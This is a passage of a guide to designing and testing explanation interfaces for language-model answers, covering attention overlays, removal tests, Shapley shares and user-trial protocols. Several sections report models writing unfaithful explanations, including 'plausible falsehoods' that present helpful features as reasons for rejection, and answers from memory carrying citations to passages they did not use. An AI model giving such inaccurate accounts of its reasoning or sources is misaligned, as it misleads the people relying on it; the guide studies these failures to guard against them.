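Red and green are a common pair for signed scores, and Naveed and colleagues used them in both of their designs, but people with the most common forms of color blindness confuse them. Boyle and colleagues chose a color-blind-friendly scheme for their heat map. Blue and orange usually work, but a plus or minus sign next to the phrase works regardless of color vision and in black-and-white printouts. In a ranked list, bars can extend to the right of a zero line for support and to the left for opposition.

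A dark background makes black text hard to read. Showing scores as text brightness instead fades the words with low scores, which may include a "not" that changes the meaning of a sentence.

### Overlays on images

In an image model, an attention map can be no more detailed than the grid of patches. *ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for teaching how such a model classifies a picture. The user points at a patch or the read-out token, and an overlay shows how much attention that patch or token gives to every other patch. Users can choose any of the model's 24 layers and any of the 16 heads in each.

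The tool divides the picture into only 3 × 3 patches. With the read-out token, each head has a 10 × 10 matrix, small enough to show all 100 weights. A more common 14 × 14 grid would give each head a 197 × 197 matrix, or 38,809 weights. Using so few patches makes the model less capable, so it may recognize a dog but get the breed wrong. Hernandez and colleagues also caution that its attention may behave differently from that of a model with smaller patches.

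This is a reasonable tradeoff for a lesson, but not for explaining a real decision. A product should keep the patches its model uses and simplify the drawing afterwards, for example by adding up the scores in each 2 × 2 block. This turns a 14 × 14 grid into a 7 × 7 grid without changing the model.

Six computer science students, five of whom already knew something about transformers, tried ViT-Explainer. They gave it an average of 90.4 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and none scored it below 85. Average workload was 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, although mental demand reached 4.0. Five of the six said the tool helped them understand attention between patches, but some couldn't tell which parts of the screen were clickable. The study didn't test whether they could draw correct conclusions from an overlay, and it included only one beginner, so it provides little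 evidence about non-specialists. It also didn't compare different levels of smoothing or opacity, so the advice on those is based on arithmetic.

Smoothing blurs the edges between patches, which looks better but adds detail that the model never produced. If two neighboring patches score 0.2 and 0.8, a smoothed map shows 0.5 at their border, although neither patch has that score. The curves may seem to trace the outline of an animal when the scores only indicate which squares it overlaps. Plain squares with visible edges represent the scores more accurately.

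Opacity decides how much of the photograph shows through. For each pixel, the screen displays

(1 − opacity) × photo + opacity × overlay

When a semi-transparent heatmap covers a photograph, the same score can appear as two different shades because the photograph shows through. If the opacity is 0.4 and the score's color has a brightness of 0.5, a patch over snow with a brightness of 0.9 comes out at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A patch with the same score over dark fur with a brightness of 0.2 comes out at 0.32. Higher opacity shrinks the difference but hides more of the picture. Turning the photograph gray and reducing its contrast helps, as does showing the original next to it. If only a few patches pass the cutoff, the program can outline them and leave the photograph unchanged.

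## Writing the conclusion and letting the reader test it

Some readers will read only the conclusion line, the sentence that summarizes the merged view, so it can't go further than the test results support.

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how long she has to submit expenses. The model has three passages to work from and answers "30 days". Only the expenses policy, passage 1, gives the deadline. The program removes the passages in every combination and has the model score the same answer each time.

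The table shows invented results for this answer and two others. In the second column of results, the staff FAQ (passage 2) repeats the deadline. In the third, the employee asks when US federal tax returns are due, and the model answers "April 15", a date that also appears in passage 1.

| Passages removed | Expenses, one source | Expenses, two sources | Tax date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
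| 1 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| All | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

### Four wordings of one result

A designer could describe the role of passage 1 in the one-source answer in at least four ways, and each needs a different test:

| Wording | Required test | Result in the example |
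|---|---|---|
| "The model looked at passage 1." | Attention weights | Averaged over all heads, 8% of the attention went to passage 1 and 11% to passage 3 |
| "Passage 1 probably influenced the answer." | A score that has predicted the effect of removals on other answers, such as AT2's | Passage 1 has the highest score |
| "Passage 1 was enough for the answer." | Keep only passage 1, then remove that too | 0.77 with passage 1 alone, 0.09 with no passages |
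| "The answer depended on passage 1." | Remove passage 1 and keep the others | The probability falls from 0.80 to 0.12 |

"Looked at" is the weakest claim but the easiest to misread as a reason for the answer. Ranked by attention, passage 3 would even come first. If the screen mentions attention, it should give the share of attention and the heads included in that figure.

The second wording includes "probably" because an AT2 score only predicts influence. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, a text influences a model if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. Writing "influenced" without "probably" would imply that someone had removed the text and checked.

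The last two wordings correspond to a pair of tests in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026). The sufficiency test gives the model only the selected sentences and checks whether it still produces the statement. The comprehensiveness test removes those sentences and checks how much of the statement remains. The run with no passages matters too, because if the answer still had a probability of 0.75 without any passages, passage 1 would pass the sufficiency test without having contributed much.

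For the one-source answer, the conclusion line could be:

> "The answer '30 days' depended on the expenses policy (passage 1). Without it, the probability of this answer falls from 0.80 to 0.12. You can check the policy to see whether the answer is right."

The line doesn't mention passage 3. Removing that passage leaves 0.78, and removing passages 2 and 3 together leaves 0.77, so the answer didn't need either.

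### When two passages state the same fact

In the two-source case, a program that removes one passage at a time would rate both as unimportant, because each can stand in for the other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme example. Three AI agents submit the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so this method gives each agent zero credit.

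The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this. It averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join, so each agent gets 14/3, or about 4.67. For the two expenses documents, passage 1 adds 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66 if it comes first and 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03 if it comes second, which averages 0.345. Passage 2 gets 0.355, and the two values add up to the whole drop of 0.70.

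These shares are useful for ranking passages, but they don't belong on the screen. A reader would think that losing passage 1 lowers the probability by 0.345, when it lowers it by 0.03. The conclusion line should describe the removals instead:

> "Either the expenses policy (passage 1) or the staff FAQ (passage 2) was enough for the model to answer '30 days'. Removing both lowers the probability of that answer from 0.80 to 0.10. This test can't show which passage the model used."

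Repeated facts are common in real documents. For questions about long reports, papers and slide decks, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for copies of the required facts outside the locations the benchmark marked as correct. A language model made the annotations, and two people checked a sample. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had such a copy. The rate was 54% for financial reports and 4% for tutorial slides. The copy was often a sentence that repeated a number from a chart.

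Yuan and colleagues then tested four models on questions with copies, using only questions the models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the marked location but became wrong when they hid every known copy. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, but the effect is large. Even hiding every copy doesn't show which one the model read, which is why the line above ends as it does.

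The program can test every combination of three passages, but 20 passages would take more than a million runs, so it has to find likely copies first. Searching for "30 days" would find both documents, but also passages about other 30-day deadlines. When Yuan and colleagues hid every place that contained the key words, without checking that it stated the fact, they covered three times as much of the page. Hiding automatically found copies that had passed such a check closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all the annotated ones.

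### When the interface should decline

In the tax example, the probability is still 0.71 after the program removes everything. No passage reaches the threshold, so the screen should decline to name one:

> "This test can't show whether the answer came from your documents. Removing all of them only lowers the probability of 'April 15' from 0.80 to 0.71."

The model may have copied the date from passage 1 even though it could also have produced the date from memory, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the documents.

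A substitution test can help show whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a year, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, so a citation doesn't establish that the model used the passages.

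The result depends on how the program changes the value. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, but 16.3% did when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The largest model gave the false value but also objected to it in about a quarter of its records. The program should therefore make small, believable changes. It should also make them everywhere, including in passage titles, because Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

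For the tax date, the program could change April 15 to April 18 in every passage. If the model then answers "April 18", the screen can display "When we changed the date in your documents, the answer changed too." This shows that the model follows the documents when they conflict with its memory, which is good but not conclusive evidence that it relied on them for its original answer.

Checks that need less computation did poorly. Abbas and colleagues measured how often a method ranks an answer from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages, where guessing scores 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, and checking whether a passage supports the answer did no better than chance. The best signal, which compares the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. They consider even this too inaccurate to flag individual answers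 in a product.

### Where the caveats go

A caveat should correct the mistake that readers are most likely to make with this result, so it belongs directly after the claim. When the result involves one source, that mistake is treating the answer's dependence on the source as proof that the answer is right. When it involves two, the mistake is assuming that the model read a particular one. A general notice at the bottom of the page, such as "AI can make mistakes", doesn't correct either mistake.

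Caveats also take up space. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for rejected applicants, with a limit of 250 words. For law school applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes stated that race and gender had played no role. Explanations with this disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's less important features, compared with 23.6% without it. The disclaimers appeared more often for non-white applicants, who therefore got less information about their own cases. One specific caveat per conclusion is probably a good limit, with the rest behind a link.

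### Showing disagreement without burying the reader

Heads, methods and tests will often disagree, and if the screen reports every conflict, people will learn to skip the warnings. A conflict should appear on the first screen only if it could change which passage the reader opens or how far the reader trusts the conclusion.

Attention heads do different jobs, so some disagreement between them is normal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* illustrates this by using three colors to mark what three heads attended to in the same text. This works for three heads and a technical reader. But the picture divides each head's weights by that head's own maximum, so a head with only weak links to the text looks as strong as the others. For a non-specialist, the screen can show one sentence about the groups of heads, and only when no passage accounts for more than half of the heads' total estimated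 influence.

If AT2 ranks passage 1 first and a gradient method ranks passage 2 first, the program shouldn't average the two scores, because they have different units. It can remove each passage separately, then both together, and report the effect. If the team can't run these tests, the conclusion should name both candidates: "One method ranked passage 1 first, and the other ranked passage 2 first."

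The conclusion is based on the removal test (ablation), but the merged attention score may have given another passage darker shading. In the one-source example, passage 3 received more attention than passage 1. A second line, only needed when the shading and the conclusion disagree, can explain the mismatch: "Passage 3 received more attention, but removing it barely changes the answer."

Before the program shows such a line, it should remove the highest-scoring passages together, in case they state the same fact.

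These rules are untested, and a product team would need to find out how many warnings its users actually read.

### PatchLens: an experiment in one gesture

With only a conclusion line, readers have to trust the test behind it. The PatchLens interface, by Lincroft and colleagues, lets people run a test themselves. It is for learners and shows the model's internal states rather than its attention weights, but it solves a similar design problem.

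The main display is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the closest word according to logit lens, the technique from the earlier workshop, with darker shading for higher probability. Clicking a cell opens a ranked list of words and dims the cells that couldn't have passed information to it. About 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, so users of larger models can collapse some.

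To run an experiment, the learner enters two similar prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same unfinished sentence about the Colosseum. Each prompt gets its own grid. The learner drags a cell from the first grid to the same layer of the second, which copies the internal state from the first run into the second. This technique is called activation patching. A third grid shows the result, with different colors for the inserted state, the cells that changed and the cells the change couldn't reach. In the example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers "Paris" instead of "Rome" after a patch at layer 20.

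The patch shows that this state was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but not that the model stores the information only there.

Lincroft and colleagues wanted each view to include, alongside its result, a plain explanation of what the technique shows and what it doesn't. They argue that people won't read a caveat together with the result if it appears somewhere else. They acknowledge that the finished tool only partly follows this rule, since its explanations are spread over welcome slides, walkthroughs, a guide to the grid, a glossary, hints and FAQs.

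#### What the pilot changed

Ten philosophy graduate students with little or no background in AI tried the first complete version for two hours, with a worksheet and a short introduction from an instructor. The nine who completed the System Usability Scale gave it a mean score of 51.9 out of 100 (range 32.5 to 75), below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. With so few people, the score is mainly a sign that something was wrong.

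The written comments were more useful. Participants couldn't navigate the tool without outside guidance, so Lincroft and colleagues built that guidance into it as a walkthrough. They also added a tooltip to an unclear control and expanded the tutorial, because several participants had forgotten the difference between the two techniques. Two participants lost confidence in the tool after a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results. The new version removes such spaces automatically.

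Lincroft and colleagues kept the grid dense, although two participants found the interface crowded, because a dense grid shows how a prediction develops across the layers. They also declined a request to allow patching in several places at once, since it would have made the experiment harder to understand.

Both decisions are reasonable for a lesson but wouldn't suit a screen that explains an answer. An employee checking an expenses deadline doesn't need to see every layer. And a single patch, like a single removal, may have no effect if the model holds the information in two places.

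#### A simpler version for passages

The direct test is easier to build for documents. The screen can show a checkbox next to each passage and the answer's probability above the list. In the one-source example, unchecking the expenses policy lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.12. Three passages have only eight combinations, so the program can calculate all the results in advance and show them immediately.

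When there are two sources, unchecking the policy only changes the probability to 0.77, and a reader who stops there will draw the wrong conclusion. The screen should immediately add, "The staff FAQ may contain the same fact. Remove both?" A short note next to the number can explain that the test rescores the original answer and doesn't write a new one.

### Explanations written by a language model

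A designer could also have a language model write the explanation from the scores. The text will probably be easier to read than a heat map, and it can point out a pattern a beginner would miss. But the model may add a reason that isn't in the data.

#### A check that approves the wrong thing

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a tool that generates explanations this way. One of its pages has a heat map of how strongly each input token influenced each output token of a 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of the heat map and a list of the most important scores, and describes them in plain language. It then splits its text into separate claims. A program checks the numerical claims against the data, and the same model judges the others. Users see the result of each check.

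Between 87% and 92% of the claims about these heat maps passed, depending on how the tool had calculated the scores. However, an explanation can pass without being true. One claim was that the word "The" had mattered because it "set the formal tone and introduced the subject matter". The tool marked this claim as verified because the word's average score, 0.16, was above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the statement that "The" had influence, but not the reason given. Another claim passed because its justification was "plausible", which a faithfulness check should not accept as grounds for passing.

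Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA with 18 computer science students. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and experts 100%. The researchers suggest that ELIA's explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts, but the study had no comparison group without the explanations, and the questions may simply have been easy.

#### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often such texts contradict the data. They had five language models explain rejections in lending, employment and education. Each model received the three most important features with their scores from SHAP, a method that gives each feature of an application a positive or negative share of the prediction. The table shows how often, in percent, each model correctly stated a feature's value, the direction of its effect and its rank.

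| Model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. When all three features favored a student, some models invented a problem, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class.

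The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, more women than men had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. A better model mostly solves this, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show. But these models were given the direction of each effect, whereas attention weights have no sign, so a model explaining an attention map has to guess whether a word helped or hurt.

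#### Does the text describe the model at all?

A fluent explanation may be based on the input text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested systems that translate a model's internal states into words. On some tasks, the describing model could have worked out everything in the descriptions from the original input. A designer can run a similar control by asking for an explanation of the same answer without the scores, or with them shuffled. If the explanation barely changes, it isn't based on the scores.

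Asking a model to explain its own answer has the same problem. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that models mentioned in their explanations with the concepts that changed their answers, and found that some explanations were plausible but unfaithful. In the sentence-removal study, the sentences that models named as the basis for their statements also did badly on one measure, because the statements survived better without those sentences than with only them.

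#### Fixed sentences may work better

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared two ways of turning the same scores into an explanation. The scores came from changing parts of a passage and measuring the effect on a model's answer. One version filled in a template, "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most influential text. For the other, GPT-4o mini turned the evidence into one fluent sentence. Another language model then had to predict how the model being explained would answer a different question about the same passage.

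The template raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while the rewritten version raised it by about 2. Naming single words instead of sentences made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning from the model itself gave the largest gain, 18 to 24 points, but much of that gain remained when the reasoning came from a different model, so it was partly due to information about the passage. The predictor was also a language model, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely this matches human understanding.

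A template is the safer choice for a conclusion line because the program controls every claim. A language model could still translate the line or answer follow-up questions if a program checks each passage, number and direction against the test results. The program should also reject any reason that no test examined. For example, the model might write, "The answer depended on the expenses policy because it is the most authoritative source." The removal test supports only the part before "because", so the screen should show only that part.

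## Testing the interface with non-specialists

An interface can follow all of this advice and still mislead people, so the team has to test it with its intended readers. The team also has to choose what to measure, because people may like an explanation they misread, or read one correctly and still accept a wrong answer.

### Five measures of success

The table applies five measures to the assistant that answers "30 days" to the question about expenses.

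| Measure | Example question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | "How satisfied are you with this explanation?" | Whether the person understood it |
| Ease of use | "Was this screen easy to use?" | Whether the person drew a correct conclusion |
| Knowledge of transformers | "Why does a layer have several heads?" | Whether the person can read this screen |
| Correct reading | "Which passage, if removed, would change this answer?" | Whether the person acts sensibly on it |
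| Better decisions | "Would you wait until day 25 to submit your claim?" | Whether the explanation is faithful |

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, separated liking an explanation from understanding it by using "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no new information. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary retirees to claim Social Security, the US state pension. During ten practice rounds, one group got useful explanations, another got placebic ones and a third got none. All three then did ten more rounds without help.

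The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with placebic explanations, but both were equally satisfied with their explanations, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference. The advantage over no explanation was less clear. People with useful explanations earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than people with none, but the difference in average error was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

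High ratings for ease of use have the same weakness. The students who gave ViT-Explainer high ratings never had to draw a conclusion from an overlay.

Knowing how transformers work is also different from understanding a particular screen. Someone who can explain why a layer has several heads may still assume the darkest passage is the reason for the answer, while an employee who has never heard of attention can understand the conclusion line about the expenses policy.

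Even a user who reads the explanation correctly may not make a better decision. Suppose the policy allows 30 days for travel and 14 days for equipment, and the employee has bought a keyboard. She may correctly conclude that the answer depended on the policy but still miss the deadline because she never opens the policy.

A team might use language models as test readers to save money. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 this way, collecting 2,730 judgments about forecasts of a household's electricity use. The written explanations came from a method that had scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality in earlier work, but they didn't improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks. The models correctly estimated the size of a forecast's error 41.7% of the time with the feature scores and error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had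 the written explanation. The explanations also seemed to make them worse at noticing forecasts that were unreliable because the input was unusual.

The result is a good reason to distrust quality scores, but it can't show how people would react to the same text. Language models may help find confusing questions before a trial, but the trial still needs human participants.

### Two trials of teaching tools

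Two trials from 2026 tested how much non-specialists learn from interfaces that show the inside of a transformer. In one, Cho and colleagues gave each of 90 people Transformer Explainer, a blog post or a video series to study for up to 45 minutes. Participants then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

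This is decent evidence that the tool teaches people about transformers, with two reservations. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.042, still below the usual limit of 0.05 but less convincing. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, for reasons such as rushing the quiz or failing simple questions about the material. Each group had its own check questions, so if one group's check was harder, the people remaining in that group would have been more diligent.

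The advantage was also less certain on the two questions about attention itself, where the tool's users did only marginally better than the others (p = 0.056 for each comparison).

The video group's results are a reason not to rely on self-ratings. Its members rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. One member, who gave a rating of 4 out of 5, later admitted, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details."

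Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in a trial with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. After using one of the tools, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
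| Mental demand, median from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower, with a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34. They may have learned considerably less or about the same, but they are unlikely to have learned much more. The trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 points.

The estimated gap also depends on which questions and participants are included. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach, and leaving that question out reduces the gap to 0.91 points out of 12. Adding back six people whom Lincroft and colleagues had excluded reduces it to 0.54 points out of 13.

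PatchLens users reported significantly lower mental demand, but this doesn't mean they understood more. Their self-ratings were higher than their scores on six of the nine learning objectives, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer users. To compare ratings with scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted the five-point ratings into percentages, so that a 3 counts as 50%. They treat this as a convenience for display, and the exact size of the gaps means little. Still, a team that had collected only self-ratings would have thought that PatchLens users understood slightly more than Transformer Explainer users.

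PatchLens users more often had trouble with the controls, while Transformer Explainer users more often struggled with technical terms. Testers should therefore ask participants what confused them, since tools with the same score may need different fixes, such as a simpler layout or simpler words.

Neither trial tested conclusions drawn from merged attention. Both quizzes covered how models work in general, not what a particular answer depended on. The smaller studies by Carvallo and colleagues and by Xiao and Legrady mainly collected ratings, so they don't fill this gap.

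### Highlights can make people too trusting

Highlights may also change whether people accept an answer, even when the highlights are meaningless. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance. Other participants saw the prediction of a classifier that was right 87% of the time. They followed it in 78.7% of cases when they also saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the classifier, and in 73.4% when the same number of words were highlighted at random. Even with random highlights, people followed the classifier significantly more often than when they saw only its prediction.

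If the model is usually right, people who agree with it more often will also be more accurate. Someone who always followed this classifier would score 87% without reading any reviews. A test in which nearly all the model's answers are right can therefore make a useless explanation look helpful.

The classifier is old, but highlights in language models' answers can have a similar effect. *HoT* (2025) presents a way of prompting a model to mark the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its answer. In a trial, 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right. One group saw answers with highlights, and the other saw answers from the same set without them. Half of the answers were wrong.

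| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made people faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. If c is the share of right answers, the gain on right answers makes up for the loss on wrong ones when

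0.057c = 0.174(1 − c)

which gives c ≈ 0.75. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would judge about 82 of 100 answers correctly with highlights and 78 without. But they would also accept 4.5 of the 10 wrong answers, up from 2.8. That may be a reasonable trade for a quiz but not for a clinician's risk score. The trial had no group with random highlights, so it can't show whether the choice of words or the mere presence of color caused the effect.

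Citations can have this effect too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. They report that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the program had picked the citations at random from other people's questions, although random citations increased trust less than relevant ones.

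Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even though they only had to move the mouse over a number. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. Interfaces that rely on readers to open the cited passage should therefore record how many do.

The type of question may also matter, so a team should test the kinds of question its users ask. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to judge their trust in a pair of answers before and after seeing an explanation. Showing the source raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Trust didn't always match the quality of the answer.

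Sources can also help people catch mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often participants were right when the model was wrong:

| What participants saw with the wrong answer | Participants who were right |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

These scores are all low, but sources helped most when no explanation came with them. People also spent longer on the task when they had sources, which suggests that at least some read them. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the benefit may disappear with poor ones.

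*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports interviews in which people saw highlighted words without any explanation. Those who couldn't make sense of the highlights either ignored them or made up reasons unrelated to how the model worked. A multiple-choice test would miss such reasons, so it helps to ask some participants to explain their answers.

### A test protocol

The following protocol tests the expenses assistant, but it should work for other products that answer from documents. Nobody has validated it as a whole. The team randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups, all of which see the question, the answer and the three passages.

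| Group | What it also sees |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Random highlights | As much shading as on the full screen, placed at random |
| Plain ablation | The conclusion line with the result of the removal test |
| Full screen | The conclusion line, the merged attention shading, the removal checkboxes and the groups of heads |

Comparing the full screen against giving no explanation shows whether the interface helps at all. Comparing it with the plain ablation result shows whether the other features add anything to one good sentence. The random highlights show how much shading alone changes people's decisions.

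All groups should get the same description of the assistant. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people worked faster and better when they believed an AI system was helping them, even though the system was fake and the researchers had told them to expect poor results. If only one group hears that the assistant has a "new explanation feature", that alone could change that group's scores.

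#### The cases

Each participant works through 12 cases in random order. Half of the answers are right and half are wrong.

| Type of case | Number | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| One passage decided the answer | 6 | That passage |
| Two passages state the same fact | 2 | Neither alone, but both together |
| The model could answer without the documents | 2 | No passage |
| The explanation names the wrong passage | 2 | The passage that the removal test identifies |

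The team establishes the correct reading beforehand by removing the passages in every combination and applying the threshold from the specification. It should also try the cases on a few people without showing them any explanation. If almost everyone gets a case right just by reading the passages, the team can't use that case to tell whether the interface helps.

Each wrong answer needs a mistake that a careful reader can find, such as "30 days" for the employee who bought a keyboard. Each wrong explanation also needs a clue, such as a conclusion line and shading that both point to a passage about the canteen's opening hours when only the expenses policy mentions a deadline. Users of the full screen could also discover that the explanation is wrong by unchecking the passages. Without any clue, the test would penalize people for trusting the only information they had. The team should tell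 participants afterwards which answers and explanations were wrong.

#### The questions

After each case, participants answer four questions:

1. "If we removed one passage and checked the same answer again, which removal would make the answer much less likely?" The options are the three passages and "none of them alone".
2. "What if we removed all three?" The options are "much less likely" and "about as likely".
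3. "Would you act on this answer?"
4. "How sure are you that your answer to question 1 is right, from 0% to 100%?"

Only the first two questions test how well people understand the explanation. Question 2 distinguishes a repeated fact from an answer the model could give without the documents, since "none of them alone" is correct in both cases. The percentages in question 4 can be compared directly with the share of correct answers. If people are 80% sure on average but only 60% of their answers are correct, they are overconfident by 20 points.

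The program should also record how long people take and whether they open the passages. In two of the cases, participants explain their choice in their own words.

#### The participants

Participants should resemble the product's users, and the team needs to check that they are non-specialists. Four people in the PatchLens trial filled in the entry survey repeatedly, changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified. Lincroft and colleagues later excluded them. A survey that allows only one attempt and doesn't reveal who qualifies would prevent most of this.

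Before the trial, the team should write down its rules for excluding participants, and it should use the same rules in every group. It should also report results with everyone included, since the PatchLens comparison shows how much a few participants can change an estimate.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose 60% of people without an explanation find the right passage, and the team wants to be able to detect an increase to 75%. If each person gives one answer, the number of people needed per group is

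n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.75, and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The result is

n = (1.298 + 0.549)² / 0.15² ≈ 152

Four groups therefore need 608 people. If the team excludes as large a share as Cho and colleagues did, it has to recruit about 865. With 30 people per group and one answer each, the test could reliably detect an increase from 60% only if it reached about 91%.

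Having several cases per person reduces the number, but not in proportion, because someone who misreads one case will probably misread others. If ρ is the correlation between one person's answers, m cases are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 12 cases and ρ = 0.2, each person provides 3.75 independent answers, so 41 people per group would be enough. But only two cases have a wrong explanation, and those two are worth just 1.67 answers. To detect the same increase there, the team would need 92 people per group. It won't know ρ before a pilot, and 152 is safe for any value from 0 to 1.

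The calculation assumes one main comparison, which should be the full screen against no explanation. If comparisons between the full screen and each of the other three groups are equally important, the team needs a stricter limit on false alarms, which raises the number from 152 to about 203.

Adding participants doesn't make up for unrepresentative cases. Lincroft and colleagues analyzed their quiz with a model that treats both the people and the questions as samples from larger sets, so its estimate is appropriately less certain when the result depends on a few questions. The same analysis would suit this test.

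### Pass and fail

The team should set its pass marks before it sees any results. The pass marks below are judgment calls for a low-risk product like the expenses assistant, and a clinical product needs stricter ones.

| Check | Pass mark for the full screen | What to change after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right passage | At least 75% correct, and significantly more than with no explanation | Remove the shading if the plain ablation group passes, or rewrite the conclusion line if neither group does |
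| Repeated facts and answers from memory | At least 75% correct on questions 1 and 2 together | Show the result of removing several passages first, and hide the shading when no single passage reaches the threshold |
| Accepting wrong answers | The 95% interval for the increase over no explanation stays below 10 points | Remove the shading, and show the relevant sentence of the passage next to the answer |
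| Noticing wrong explanations | Significantly more people find the right passage than with the plain ablation result | Move the removal checkboxes to the top of the screen |
| Confidence | On average, no more than 10 points above the share of correct answers | Shorten the conclusion line and put the caveat directly after it |

If each group has 152 people, each person judges six wrong answers, and the correlation between one person's responses is ρ = 0.2, the margin of error on the rate of accepting wrong answers is about 6 points either way. The highlights in the *HoT* trial raised that rate by 17 points, so they would clearly fail this test.

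Here is an invented set of results:

| | No explanation | Random highlights | Plain ablation | Full screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right passage | 58% | 55% | 78% | 77% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 40% | 49% | 38% | 47% |
| Average confidence | 62% | 70% | 80% | 88% |

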